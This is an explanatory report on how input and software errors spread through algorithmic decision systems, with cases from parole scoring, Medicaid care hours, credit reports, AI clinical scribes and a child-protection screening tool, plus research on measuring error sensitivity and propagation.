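In July 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had been in prison for 26 years and hadn't broken a disciplinary rule in the last ten. The board cited his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" as a significant concern. COMPAS is a commercial tool that calculates risk scores from a questionnaire, part of which an evaluator completes. Rebecca Wexler, a defence lawyer Rodríguez had written to, describes the case in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). The problem was that the evaluator had ticked yes to question 19: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

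Rodríguez couldn't calculate how the answer had affected his score, because the company that sells COMPAS treats its weights as a trade secret. Instead, he compared results with other prisoners and found one whose answers matched his own except on question 19. Then an evaluator reassessed another man and changed that answer from yes to no, and the man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. That change is only a rough guide to how much the error affected Rodríguez's score, but it suggests that one wrong yes-or-no answer could move a score across most of the scale.

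COMPAS also takes a prisoner's official disciplinary record as an input. A simple check could have alerted someone to the contradiction between a clean recent record and a yes to question 19.

In September 2016 the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody redid the assessment. The board saw the same high score in January 2017 and granted the prisoner parole. Since the board had both refused and granted parole with the same wrong score, it is hard to know whether it would have released him six months earlier if the score had been correct.

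### Miscoded care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to pay for carers who help disabled people at home. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes how Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, used to get 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment. In 2016 the state began to use an algorithm, which worked much like a decision tree, to sort people into levels of care by their answers to a long questionnaire. For some people, a score of 3 instead of 4 on one of a few items meant dozens fewer hours of care a month.

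Some of the cuts were mistakes. The Markup (2020) reports that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced care hours for hundreds of people. A person could lose care even if the nurse recorded every answer correctly. Everyone with the same condition was exposed to the same fault, and no opposite errors offset it. The algorithm's designer later disputed that leaving out diabetes was an error, but the vendor admitted the fault with cerebral palsy. Advocates discovered the problems only after suing the state.

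The coding faults explain only part of the harm. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, about 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 members faced cuts, and many of these came from the formula working as its designers intended. Without ruling on the coding, a judge barred the state from using the formula in May 2018 because the state had not given the public adequate notice, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool* reports.

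De Liban also found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Running existing members' assessments through the new formula before launch would have produced an estimate. The issue will soon affect more people, because Medicaid and the food-aid programme SNAP will check eligibility more often from 2027, and states are giving some of that work to AI. Axios warns that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two applications, can cause people who are entitled to help to lose it.

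### Errors in credit files

The best measurements of how input errors change decisions come from US credit reports. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of 1,001 people, selected to match the general public, who reviewed 2,968 of their credit reports with a helper. When they found errors, they disputed them with the credit bureaus, and the company behind the widely used FICO score recalculated their scores.

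| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that might affect their score | 1 in 4 |
| Had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute | 1 in 5 |
| Saw their score change | slightly more than 1 in 10 |
| Saw a change of more than 25 points | about 1 in 20 |
| Saw a change of more than 100 points | 1 in 250 |

About half of the people with a corrected error saw no change in their credit score. For about 5% of all participants, the change was large enough to affect how risky a lender would consider them and what interest rate it would offer, according to Claims Journal's *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (2013). That 5% is roughly one in four of the people with a confirmed error. The true rates could be higher, because people miss errors and have little reason to dispute those in their favour. They could also be lower, because a bureau must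 delete any item it can't verify, and some deleted items may have been accurate.

More recent figures are higher but less reliable. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of those who managed to check their reports found at least one error. More than 4,000 volunteers took part, but *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors* (2024) states that they were not nationally representative. Unlike in the FTC study, nobody verified the errors or recalculated scores.

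Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending and credit reporting, have also risen sharply, reaching about 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). That is more than double the 2024 total, and 88% of the complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The rise doesn't mean that errors have doubled, because credit-repair scammers submit large numbers of duplicate and fraudulent complaints, according to the agency's report to Congress, quoted in WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, still used the FTC's verified error rate in a briefing.

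Disputes can correct an entry in a single file, but they are a poor defence against faults in the scoring software. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* reports that Equifax, one of the three big credit bureaus, sent lenders wrong scores for several hundred thousand people because of coding errors that began after it introduced "test code" into a live scoring server. These people could have checked their entire reports and found nothing to dispute.

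A corrected error can also return. According to the consent order against Equifax, CFPB (2025), the company blocked a deleted item from reappearing only if certain fields in the new record matched the old one almost exactly. If a lender sold a disputed debt to a collector, the collector could report it under its own name and put the same error back in the file.

Some people's scores are unreliable even though their files contain no false entries. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages, incomes and backgrounds. They measured how well a common credit score predicted default using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who later defaults has a riskier score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. To include applicants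 whom lenders had rejected, Blattner and Nelson used defaults on other loans, such as car loans.

Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but neither did much to close the gap. Differences in the files themselves, such as few loans or a short history, explained about half of it. In their model of the mortgage market, the standard deviation of the random error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. If both groups had the same density of scores at the cut-off, then by the cut-off formula this error would change 2.2 times as large a share of decisions about minority applicants.

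One estimate is that equally precise scores would shrink the gaps in approval rates by about half. This figure depends on assumptions, including that risk and score errors follow bell curves. Even if those assumptions are wrong, an applicant with a thin credit file can't get a bureau to correct loan records that don't exist.

### Two ways to measure sensitivity

Developers can add errors at rising rates and watch the model's performance. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, spoils 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and then 80% of the values in one feature or a group of related features, retrains the model each time, and tests it on clean data. The profile has three parts:

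- the correlation between error rate and performance, with its sign reversed, so that +1 means performance falls in a straight line as errors increase;
- the average gain or loss over the whole range of error rates, as a share of the clean model's performance, so that −0.10 means an average loss of 10%;
- the slope of each stretch over which performance only rises or only falls, which reveals any sudden collapse.

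Maurino tested 14 kinds of model on 12,330 visits to an online shop and 1,000 German credit records, running each test 30 times. Maurino measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases that the model flags. Only 44 of 728 combinations of error, feature and model (6%) changed F1 by a statistically significant average of more than 5% on the shopping data, and 77 of 980 (8%) did so on the credit data. With a threshold of 3%, the shopping count rises to 115.

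The errors improved performance in about nine out of ten of these combinations. One linear model, trained by stochastic gradient descent, accounted for 81 of the 121. In one test, its performance rose sharply as Maurino added extreme values to a minor feature, then collapsed when more than 60% of the values were wrong. He suggests that extreme values may accidentally make the rarer class easier to pick out, but he hasn't tested this. A team that cleans only the most important features in its model could miss errors in the minor ones.

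Zhu and colleagues use a program called Savage to search for the most damaging errors that could plausibly occur. The user specifies a type of error, such as missing values, and a limit on how many records it may affect. Savage then tests rules for choosing which records to corrupt. It keeps the most harmful rules, adds conditions to them and adjusts the details, rerunning the whole process of data cleaning and training each time. On a set of 905 Indian diabetes records, it selected a rule that removed values for people with diabetes who had no family history of the disease and had been pregnant at most twice. This reduced F1 from 0.95 to 0.81 with a limit of 10% of records, and to 0.36 with a limit of 30%. Earlier researchers had tested five handwritten rules on the same records, and none reduced F1 below 0.86.

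The search matters because most errors have little effect. In one comparison, the worst of 100 random attempts to corrupt 10% of the records left AUC at 0.85, while Savage's errors reduced it to 0.58. Random errors still left it at 0.85 when they affected 50% of the records. In another test, on 4,700 employee records, Zhu and colleagues tested all 5,619 possible rules for blanking out one column. About 87% of the rules lowered AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more. A developer who tried a handful of rules would probably have found nothing alarming. Random forests were less affected than single trees or small neural networks. The experiments covered seven datasets, including data on incomes, credit cards, police stops and 3.2 million mortgage applications.

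Savage does not estimate how likely its worst case is. Many of its most harmful rules depend on the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as whether a person has diabetes. That can be realistic, for example if doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem healthy, but someone who knows how the records were produced has to judge whether it is.

Both methods mainly corrupt the training data and then test the model on clean cases. In Ruth's case, a wrong value reached a model that was already trained. An agency can measure the effect of such errors by leaving its model unchanged, putting realistic errors into stored claims and recomputing the features. It can then count how many decisions change in each direction, which F1 and AUC do not show.

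### Good models and noisy data

Machine-learning engineers often reply that a good model tolerates noise, and there is plenty of evidence that this is true on average. Most of the errors in Maurino's study made no meaningful difference, random errors hardly affected AUC in the Savage comparison, and half of the corrected errors in the FTC's study did not change the score. When one of several related inputs is wrong, the others can often compensate, and random errors in different people's files tend to cancel out in any overall measure. If few cases lie near the cut-off and the errors are small and random, most people have little to worry about.

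Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, show when prediction errors matter in software that turns predictions into a plan, such as a delivery route. A wrong prediction does no harm, however large the error, as long as the best plan stays the same. Near the boundary between two plans, a slight change in the prediction can switch the plan and cause a sudden loss. The loss is small if the two plans really are almost equally good. A driver who takes a 31-minute road instead of a 30-minute one loses a minute, but a claimant who falls just over the cut-off can lose the whole payment.

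The risk also varies widely with how far a claimant's true score is below the cut-off, and the overall figure of 3% is an average across all claimants. If score errors follow a bell curve with a mean absolute size of 1.5 points, a claimant whose true score is one point below the cut-off has about a 30% chance of being flagged by mistake. The chance is about 0.4% at five points below and practically zero at ten.

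A model's tolerance of random noise doesn't protect it against a fault that moves everyone's score the same way. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 points to all of them doesn't change it. But if each of the five points just below the cut-off holds 2% of claimants, the model would flag another 10% of all claimants. Errors that cancel out across a population also still affect the people whose files are wrong. A borrower refused because of a false debt can apply to another lender, but if that lender buys the same credit report, the false debt will count against the borrower again.

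## How errors pass from one stage to the next

Each stage of a pipeline works from the output of the one before it, so an error can grow, shrink or disappear on the way to a decision.

### The largest error a chain can produce

Suppose that each stage of a pipeline turns one number into another. Stage k adds an error of its own, of at most ε_k, and multiplies any error in the number it receives by at most L_k. If e_k is the size of the error after stage k, then

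e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k × e_(k−1)

The first stage starts from a correct number, so e_1 is at most ε_1. Putting this into the formula for the second stage, and the result into the formula for the third, gives

e_2 ≤ ε_2 + L_2 × ε_1

e_3 ≤ ε_3 + L_3 × ε_2 + L_3 × L_2 × ε_1

Every later stage multiplies an early error again. For a pipeline of any length,

final error ≤ the sum, over all stages k, of ε_k × (the product of L_j for every later stage j)

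*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) derives the bound in these steps, and *BlockCert* (2025) includes a version of the proof that a computer can check.

If every stage adds an error of at most 1, the bound depends heavily on L:

| Largest possible error | Every L is 2 | Every L is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After stage 2 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
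| After stage 3 | 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 | 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 |
| After stage 10 | 1,023 | just under 2 |

*Neuro Symbolic Knowledge Reasoning for Procedural Video Question Answering* (2025) gives a general bound on the error that can build up across a pipeline. The bound depends on L, the largest factor by which a stage can multiply the error it receives. When L is exactly 1, the bound rises by the same amount with each stage. When L is below 1, the bound stays under a fixed limit, however long the pipeline, because each stage shrinks the errors passed to it.

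L also determines which stage is most worth repairing. With three stages and an L of 2, halving the first stage's error lowers the bound from 7 to 5, while halving the last stage's lowers it only to 6.5. With an L of 0.5, halving the first stage's error lowers the bound from 1.75 to only about 1.63, while halving the last stage's lowers it to 1.25.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every error is as large as possible, all the errors push the same way, and every stage magnifies them as much as it can. If each stage's error is instead always 1 in size but equally likely to be upward or downward, and L is 2, the final error averages 4 in size rather than 7, and in a quarter of cases it is only 1. A shared fault, such as a payroll feed that overstates everyone's wages, is more likely to bring the final error close to the bound.

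In Ruth Adair's case, the subtraction after the bad match passed on all of the false £150, so its L was 1. For the scoring stage, L is the model's steepest slope.

The bound does not hold at a cut-off. Claims that score 59.9 and 60.1 are almost identical, yet the agency pays one and sends the other to a reviewer, so no finite L describes that stage. The useful measure there is still how many cases errors move across the cut-off.

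### When every step has to be right

Many stages pass on a category or a piece of text, and a wrong drug name has no obvious size to multiply. A simpler model counts only whether each step is right. If every step must succeed, and the steps fail independently, the chance of a right result is the product of the steps' success rates. For 20 steps that are each right 98% of the time,

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

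About one case in three goes wrong. Each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time for 90% of cases to come out right.

This calculation often underestimates the success rate. A later step may correct an earlier error, and if half of all errors are corrected before the end, the success rate rises to about 82%. Other errors do no harm, as with Ruth's old address, which didn't matter until the agency had a letter to send.

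Errors may also be correlated. If all 20 steps fail on the same 2% of cases, perhaps because the handwriting is illegible, 98% of cases still come out right. If each step fails on a different 2%, only 60% do. A success rate of 98% per step can therefore mean anything from 60% to 98% overall, even when nothing corrects an error. An agency that has only tested its steps separately can't tell where in that range its overall success rate falls.

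### A planted fault in a chain of language models

In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how one early error affects a chain of language-model agents. Four agents worked in sequence to solve arithmetic word problems. The first extracted the relevant facts, the second set up the calculation, the third carried it out and the fourth formatted the answer. The first agent received the problem itself, and each later agent received only the previous agent's message.

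The researchers then planted a bogus step and a wrong answer in the first agent's message. They tested versions of this faulty pipeline that showed the original problem again to none, one, two or all three of the later agents. They ran each version on the same 120 problems and repeated the whole experiment with four open-weight models. They also gave each model the problems in a single call, without the pipeline.

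| Share of problems solved | One direct call | Pipeline, no fault | Pipeline with fault | Pipeline with fault, problem shown to all later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Showing later agents the problem again raised accuracy by 23.3 to 39.2 percentage points. Most of the gain came from showing it to the second agent in the chain. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 20.8% to about 53% when the second agent could read the problem, and to 60% when the third could too. Giving it to the last agent as well did not raise accuracy further. Showing the problem to the second agent added about 60 tokens (word fragments) per problem, in a pipeline that used more than 900.

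To test whether the problem's content helped, rather than just the longer prompt, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks. With every word blanked out, the faulty Qwen3-14B pipeline solved 22% as many problems as a fault-free pipeline whose agents could all read the problem. That figure rose to 69% when every word was visible. On all four models, accuracy rose as more words became visible, which suggests that the agents recovered by using the problem's content.

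Part of the gain from showing the problem again had little to do with the fault. Even without a fault, the pipeline scored lower than one direct call on three of the four models. On the fourth, Phi-4, it scored 5.8 points higher, which could be chance. Dividing the work had evidently lost information, and showing the problem again restored it. This raised the fault-free Qwen3-14B pipeline's score from 56.7% to 86.7%. The fault-free Phi-4 pipeline did not improve, so the 39.2-point gain on Phi-4 when the fault was present came from recovering from it.

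Two other remedies did worse. Sending later agents all the earlier agents' messages, including the planted fault, along with the problem made no detectable difference on three models and lowered accuracy on Llama. The researchers also added an inspector, an agent that checked the work. The share of problems solved was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could read the problem than when it could not. On both Qwen models, an inspector without access to the problem did not change any result. In pipelines with no fault, an inspector without that access lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama.

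All four models are small by current standards, and the researchers switched off their "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. A stronger model might have detected the bogus step. The main results also come from one type of task and one fault, always planted in the same place. With Llama, the fault caused no detectable drop in performance, because the pipeline solved so few problems anyway. When Bu and colleagues tried other kinds of reasoning, the fault lowered performance on tasks that required tracking a changing situation, and performance then recovered. The fault had little effect on yes-or-no questions.

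The experiment deliberately limited each agent to the previous message, which no widely used framework for language-model agents does by default. When there was no fault, a three-stage version of the pipeline did about as well as one direct call. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when an early stage makes an error and later stages have nothing to check it against, though it is only weak evidence against pipelines in general.

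### Two cases in which errors spread less

Other researchers have found that upstream errors explain only a small part of later errors. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, used a chain of language models to process the peer reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers. The chain split each review into separate opinions, sorted these by topic, and looked for opinions that the paper's authors or another reviewer disputed. It then used the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary, to help decide who was right. Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers.

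The students checked two paths through the chain, and errors were counted by the number of words of review text affected. On the path that settled disputes between reviewers and authors, only 15.73% of the words that the final stage got wrong were in text where an earlier stage had also made an error. On the path for disputes between reviewers, the figure was 3.17%.

An upstream fault made a later error considerably more likely. On the first path, the final stage got 31.41% of words wrong when the earlier work was sound and 47.45% when it was flawed. Upstream faults contributed little to the total mainly because they were rare. Of every 100 words, 89 had no upstream fault, and the final stage got about 28 of them wrong. It got about 5 of the other 11 wrong. If half the words had had upstream faults and the two error rates had stayed the same, about 60% of the wrong words would have had an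 upstream fault.

Upstream repairs would probably prevent less than 15.73% of the errors, because some of the text with faults would have gone wrong anyway. If repairs brought its error rate down to the 31.41% of the other text, the total number of wrong words would fall by only about 5%. The true effect could be smaller, because a confusing review can lead to errors at both stages without the first error causing the second. Deng and colleagues found that errors clustered in this way, with the final decisions all correct for 48% of papers and all wrong for 18%. The figure for the second path is weak evidence because it is based on only two entries with upstream faults.

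Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, modelled errors in a self-driving car. One stage detects objects in camera images and laser scans, and the next works out where those objects are. The model distinguishes primary errors, which a stage makes on good input, from propagated errors, which bad input triggers. The rate of errors in the second stage at time t is

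rate(t) = λ + the sum, over earlier upstream errors, of α × exp(−β × time since that error)

Here λ is the constant rate of primary errors, α is how much an upstream error initially raises the error rate, and β is how quickly that effect fades. If β is 0.3 per second, half the effect is gone after 2.3 seconds and 95% after ten.

The researchers assumed this decay because a car acts mainly on its latest sensor data, which correct or replace earlier data. They tested the model on simulated drives of 200 seconds, using the first 180 seconds to predict the number of errors in the last 20. It predicted errors clearly better than models without propagation when bad weather came and went, but only slightly better, if at all, when the weather stayed the same. These results support taking propagation into account, but they are weaker evidence for the exact shape of the decay, since none of the rival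 models included propagation with a different shape.

### What a later stage can check against

These cases differ mainly in what information each later stage had besides the output of earlier stages. In the strict arithmetic pipeline, later stages had no other information. In the peer-review chain, the stage that settled disputes worked from the opinion itself, the authors' reply and the meta-review, so a wrong topic label left most of the evidence intact. The car continually receives new images.

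Fresh evidence lowers L in the chain bound. Suppose one stage estimates a claimant's weekly earnings £100 too high, and the next averages that estimate with the figure from a correct payslip. Only £50 of the error remains, so L is 0.5. If the second stage gives the payslip 90% of the weight, £10 remains. But if the second figure comes from the same faulty payroll feed as the first, the whole £100 remains, even though the file now seems to contain two sources that agree.

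Ruth's reviewer was in much the same position as an agent that couldn't read the original problem. He had the linked file, which already contained the false job. Her bank statements were the equivalent of the original problem, but they arrived only on appeal. By contrast, child-protection screeners in Allegheny County can look up original records before they decide.

The frequency of upstream errors also matters. In the two studies of language models, Bu and colleagues planted a fault in every case and measured the damage, while Deng and colleagues measured the share of all errors that came from naturally occurring faults. A fault can do severe damage when it occurs and still account for few of the total errors, so an agency needs both figures to decide whether to spend money on cleaner data or on better review.

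Errors in stored records also last longer than a moving car's detection errors. A car that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect the same pedestrian in the next. The false job in Ruth's record would have counted against her as heavily in the sixth month as in the first, because nothing in the agency's routine would have replaced it.

### When generated text becomes a medical record

AI scribes are a recent example of a pipeline whose output other people rely on for years. A scribe records a consultation, speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a visit note. The doctor edits and signs the note, which then goes into the patient's record. According to *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), the quality of the note depends largely on that of the transcript, because the language model works mainly from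 the transcript.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts for errors:

| Problem in the draft | Share of the 356 drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
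| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something said in the visit | 9.3% |
| Contained an error that risked serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

In one draft, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and a third included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If the checked drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that risked serious harm. They may not have been typical, because the doctors were volunteers who judged drafts of their own visits, and most checked fewer than they were asked to.

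The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a note, though one doctor changed an average of 1.9% and another 69.3%. They left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Many of those notes may have needed no changes, since 68% of the checked drafts had no reported problem. Taylor and colleagues counted errors in the drafts but not in the signed notes, so their figures don't show what share of the errors the doctors caught.

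*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 discharge notes drafted by a language model. The audit found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each worked from the draft with the invention. Five removed it, but the least experienced left it in. The omissions seem to have mattered less, since the doctors had left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes they wrote without the model. One invention is far too few to estimate how often doctors catch such errors, but it shows that a doctor whose job is to correct a draft can miss a false procedure.

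User reports can show which kinds of error doctors notice. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports that medication errors made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments in feedback on scribes, and poor records of discussions, such as those about the risks of an operation, made up 15.1%. These percentages cover only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so they exclude any that every reader missed.

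Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written for 142 consultations, some real and some scripted. Software flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 618 remained after a filter removed the less important ones and two AI models tried to refute the rest. Clinicians then checked samples. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard used. A hospital's error rate may therefore differ from a published one because the two define errors differently.

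A language model can also produce an error from records that were correct when someone wrote them. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that at a Japanese hospital, 12 of the 19 false statements in AI-assisted summaries were of this kind, typically an early assessment presented as current. Five of the 12 were serious. A patient who needed help to walk on arrival might leave with a summary that still lists that need. Because the summary would match a genuine entry in the file, a reader would have to check the entry's date as well as its value.

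Regulation adds little protection so far. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found AI scribes making these errors, and that none of the 27 products in use is regulated as a medical device.

The doctor who signs the note is best placed to correct it because they were in the room. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. The clinician could have remembered the retraction, but a colleague who opens the record a year later has only the note, unless somebody has kept the recording.

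## Field cases in which reviewers were not misled by wrong or arbitrary scores

A reviewer who can check a score against other evidence may keep an error from affecting the decision. Researchers have measured this in two workplaces. At a child-protection hotline, a software fault produced wrong scores for about a year and a half. At a university admissions office, chance determined which of two similarly accurate models produced the score officers saw.

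### The hotline and its score

Allegheny County's hotline takes reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse. For the rest, which mostly concern neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. They have the caller's account and can search county records that hold hundreds of items about the children and adults involved, such as earlier reports and criminal history.

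In August 2016 the county added a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the two models behind it. One estimates how likely the county is to remove a child from home, and the other estimates how likely it is that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool also flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

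*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which a caseworker gathers the information and recommends a decision before running the tool. A supervisor then makes the final decision with the score in view. So when a score is wrong, one person has already judged the case without it.

### Zeros in place of a family's history

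Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool's database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so the tool could score a family with three earlier reports as if it had none. The records themselves were intact, so a worker who looked up the family would still find all three reports. Some inputs also differed because the county's information about a case, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, changed after the call.

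De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score staff saw with a corrected score calculated later from the proper data. They excluded reports that had no score, that the county was legally required to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals, as the county calls these reports, each of which may concern several children.

Staff screened in 66% of the referrals that carried the mandatory flag, and 57% of those where the flag appeared only because the score was wrong. The difference was much larger in the middle of the scale. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Referrals that should have had the flag led to an investigation about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared.

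The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among the screened-in referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those whose score was too low, and in 15% of the others. The decision to open a case is a colleague's judgement and doesn't prove maltreatment, and nobody made that judgement for the families that staff screened out.

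### Did anyone notice the fault?

Workers could produce this pattern without suspecting that the score was wrong. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12, but the tool counted one family's long history as zero. A worker who listens to the call and reads the records will probably take that family's case more seriously, whatever she thinks of the score. A worker who never looked at the score would produce the same pattern.

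Although staff often departed from the score, the tool still changed which families the county investigated. Before its launch, staff screened in 58% of the referrals that would have qualified for the flag, and afterwards they screened in 71%. The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for.

The evidence is also stronger for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. A score that is too low can leave a child in danger, while one that is too high can lead to a needless investigation of a family. Staff clearly made up for scores that were too low. They corrected scores that were too high mainly in the top band, and even there they investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families. Lower on the scale, they screened in referrals with inflated scores about as often as referrals for which the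 same score was correct.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland, where people had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh but to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

### A second analysis by the same researchers

In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a slightly different sample and a regression that took account of the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They also published counts that show how common the errors were. Of 10,946 referrals after the launch, the displayed score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and correct in only 22%. Most errors were small. The effect on the mandatory flag was very uneven:

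| | Flag appeared | Flag did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Referral should have had the flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Referral should not have had the flag | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared were missing, while only 41 referrals had a flag by mistake. If the earlier figure of 57% came from about 41 referrals, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, and the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance.

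The first paper compared wrongly flagged referrals with all flagged ones and found that staff screened in the wrongly flagged ones less often. The new analysis also compares the 41 wrongly flagged referrals with similar referrals that had no flag. Staff screened in the wrongly flagged ones more often, with odds about 2.4 times as high, though the increase fell short of the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. Both findings can be true if a false flag makes a worker more likely to investigate but reading the records partly offsets that effect. When staff did investigate the wrongly flagged families, they seemed less likely to find that the family needed services, though this result is also uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that staff showed a slight tendency towards automation bias when the flag appeared.

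The later version supports the finding about low scores more strongly. When the displayed score was too low, staff screened in the referral even more often than they did correctly scored referrals with the same corrected score. However, these families were also more likely to need services, so they were probably at higher risk than even the corrected score indicated. The researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about a case, so the errors were not random. This is to be expected when a fault replaces counts with zeros, because it can't change the count for a family whose true count is zero. The comparison is therefore useful, but not equivalent to a randomised experiment.

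Staff screened in the 1,958 referrals without their proper flag about as often as the 891 that had it. Yet the screen-in rate for referrals that should have had a flag had risen after the launch. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons: most of the 1,958 still had fairly high displayed scores, and staff may have learned from the tool to pay more attention to the kinds of history it uses. If so, the tool changed their judgement even in cases where its output was wrong.

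### Why the workers could resist a wrong score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff avoided being misled by wrong scores mainly because they could still consult the call and the original records. They also note that staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret raw records. They don't know whether people hired later would do as well.

The researchers are less sure about the effect of showing a score without an explanation. If the screen had listed "earlier reports: 0" for a family that had three, someone might have noticed the fault. But staff might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

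Staff could also get independent evidence by looking at the records, which were correct even though the tool misread them. The Allegheny results are therefore weak evidence of how often reviewers catch an error in the records themselves, like the false job in Ruth Adair's file.

### Two scores for the same applicant

A cleaner test would randomly show reviewers a better or worse score for the same person, but researchers would then be knowingly harming some people's chances. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a highly selective American university. They built two models that used past decisions to predict who would be admitted. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two.

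The two models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 in one test, but they often disagreed about individual applicants. Each model sorted applicants into ten equal groups, or deciles, scored from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applications, and when they differed, the average gap was about two deciles. Researchers call such disagreement between similarly accurate models "predictive multiplicity". For each application, admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

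Lee and colleagues use the experiment to measure algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much the human decision changes when a more favourable score is shown for the same case. Let Y_i(a) be 1 if the university would admit applicant i when officers see score a, and 0 if it would not. For a higher score H and a lower score L,

algorithmic sensitivity = E[Y_i(H) − Y_i(L)]

where E means the average over applicants. If 40% of applicants would get in with the higher score and 30% with the lower one, the sensitivity is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Zero means that the choice of score makes no difference on average, and a negative value means that officers react against the score. The definition doesn't require anyone to know which applicants deserved a place, which is useful where people disagree about what makes a decision right.

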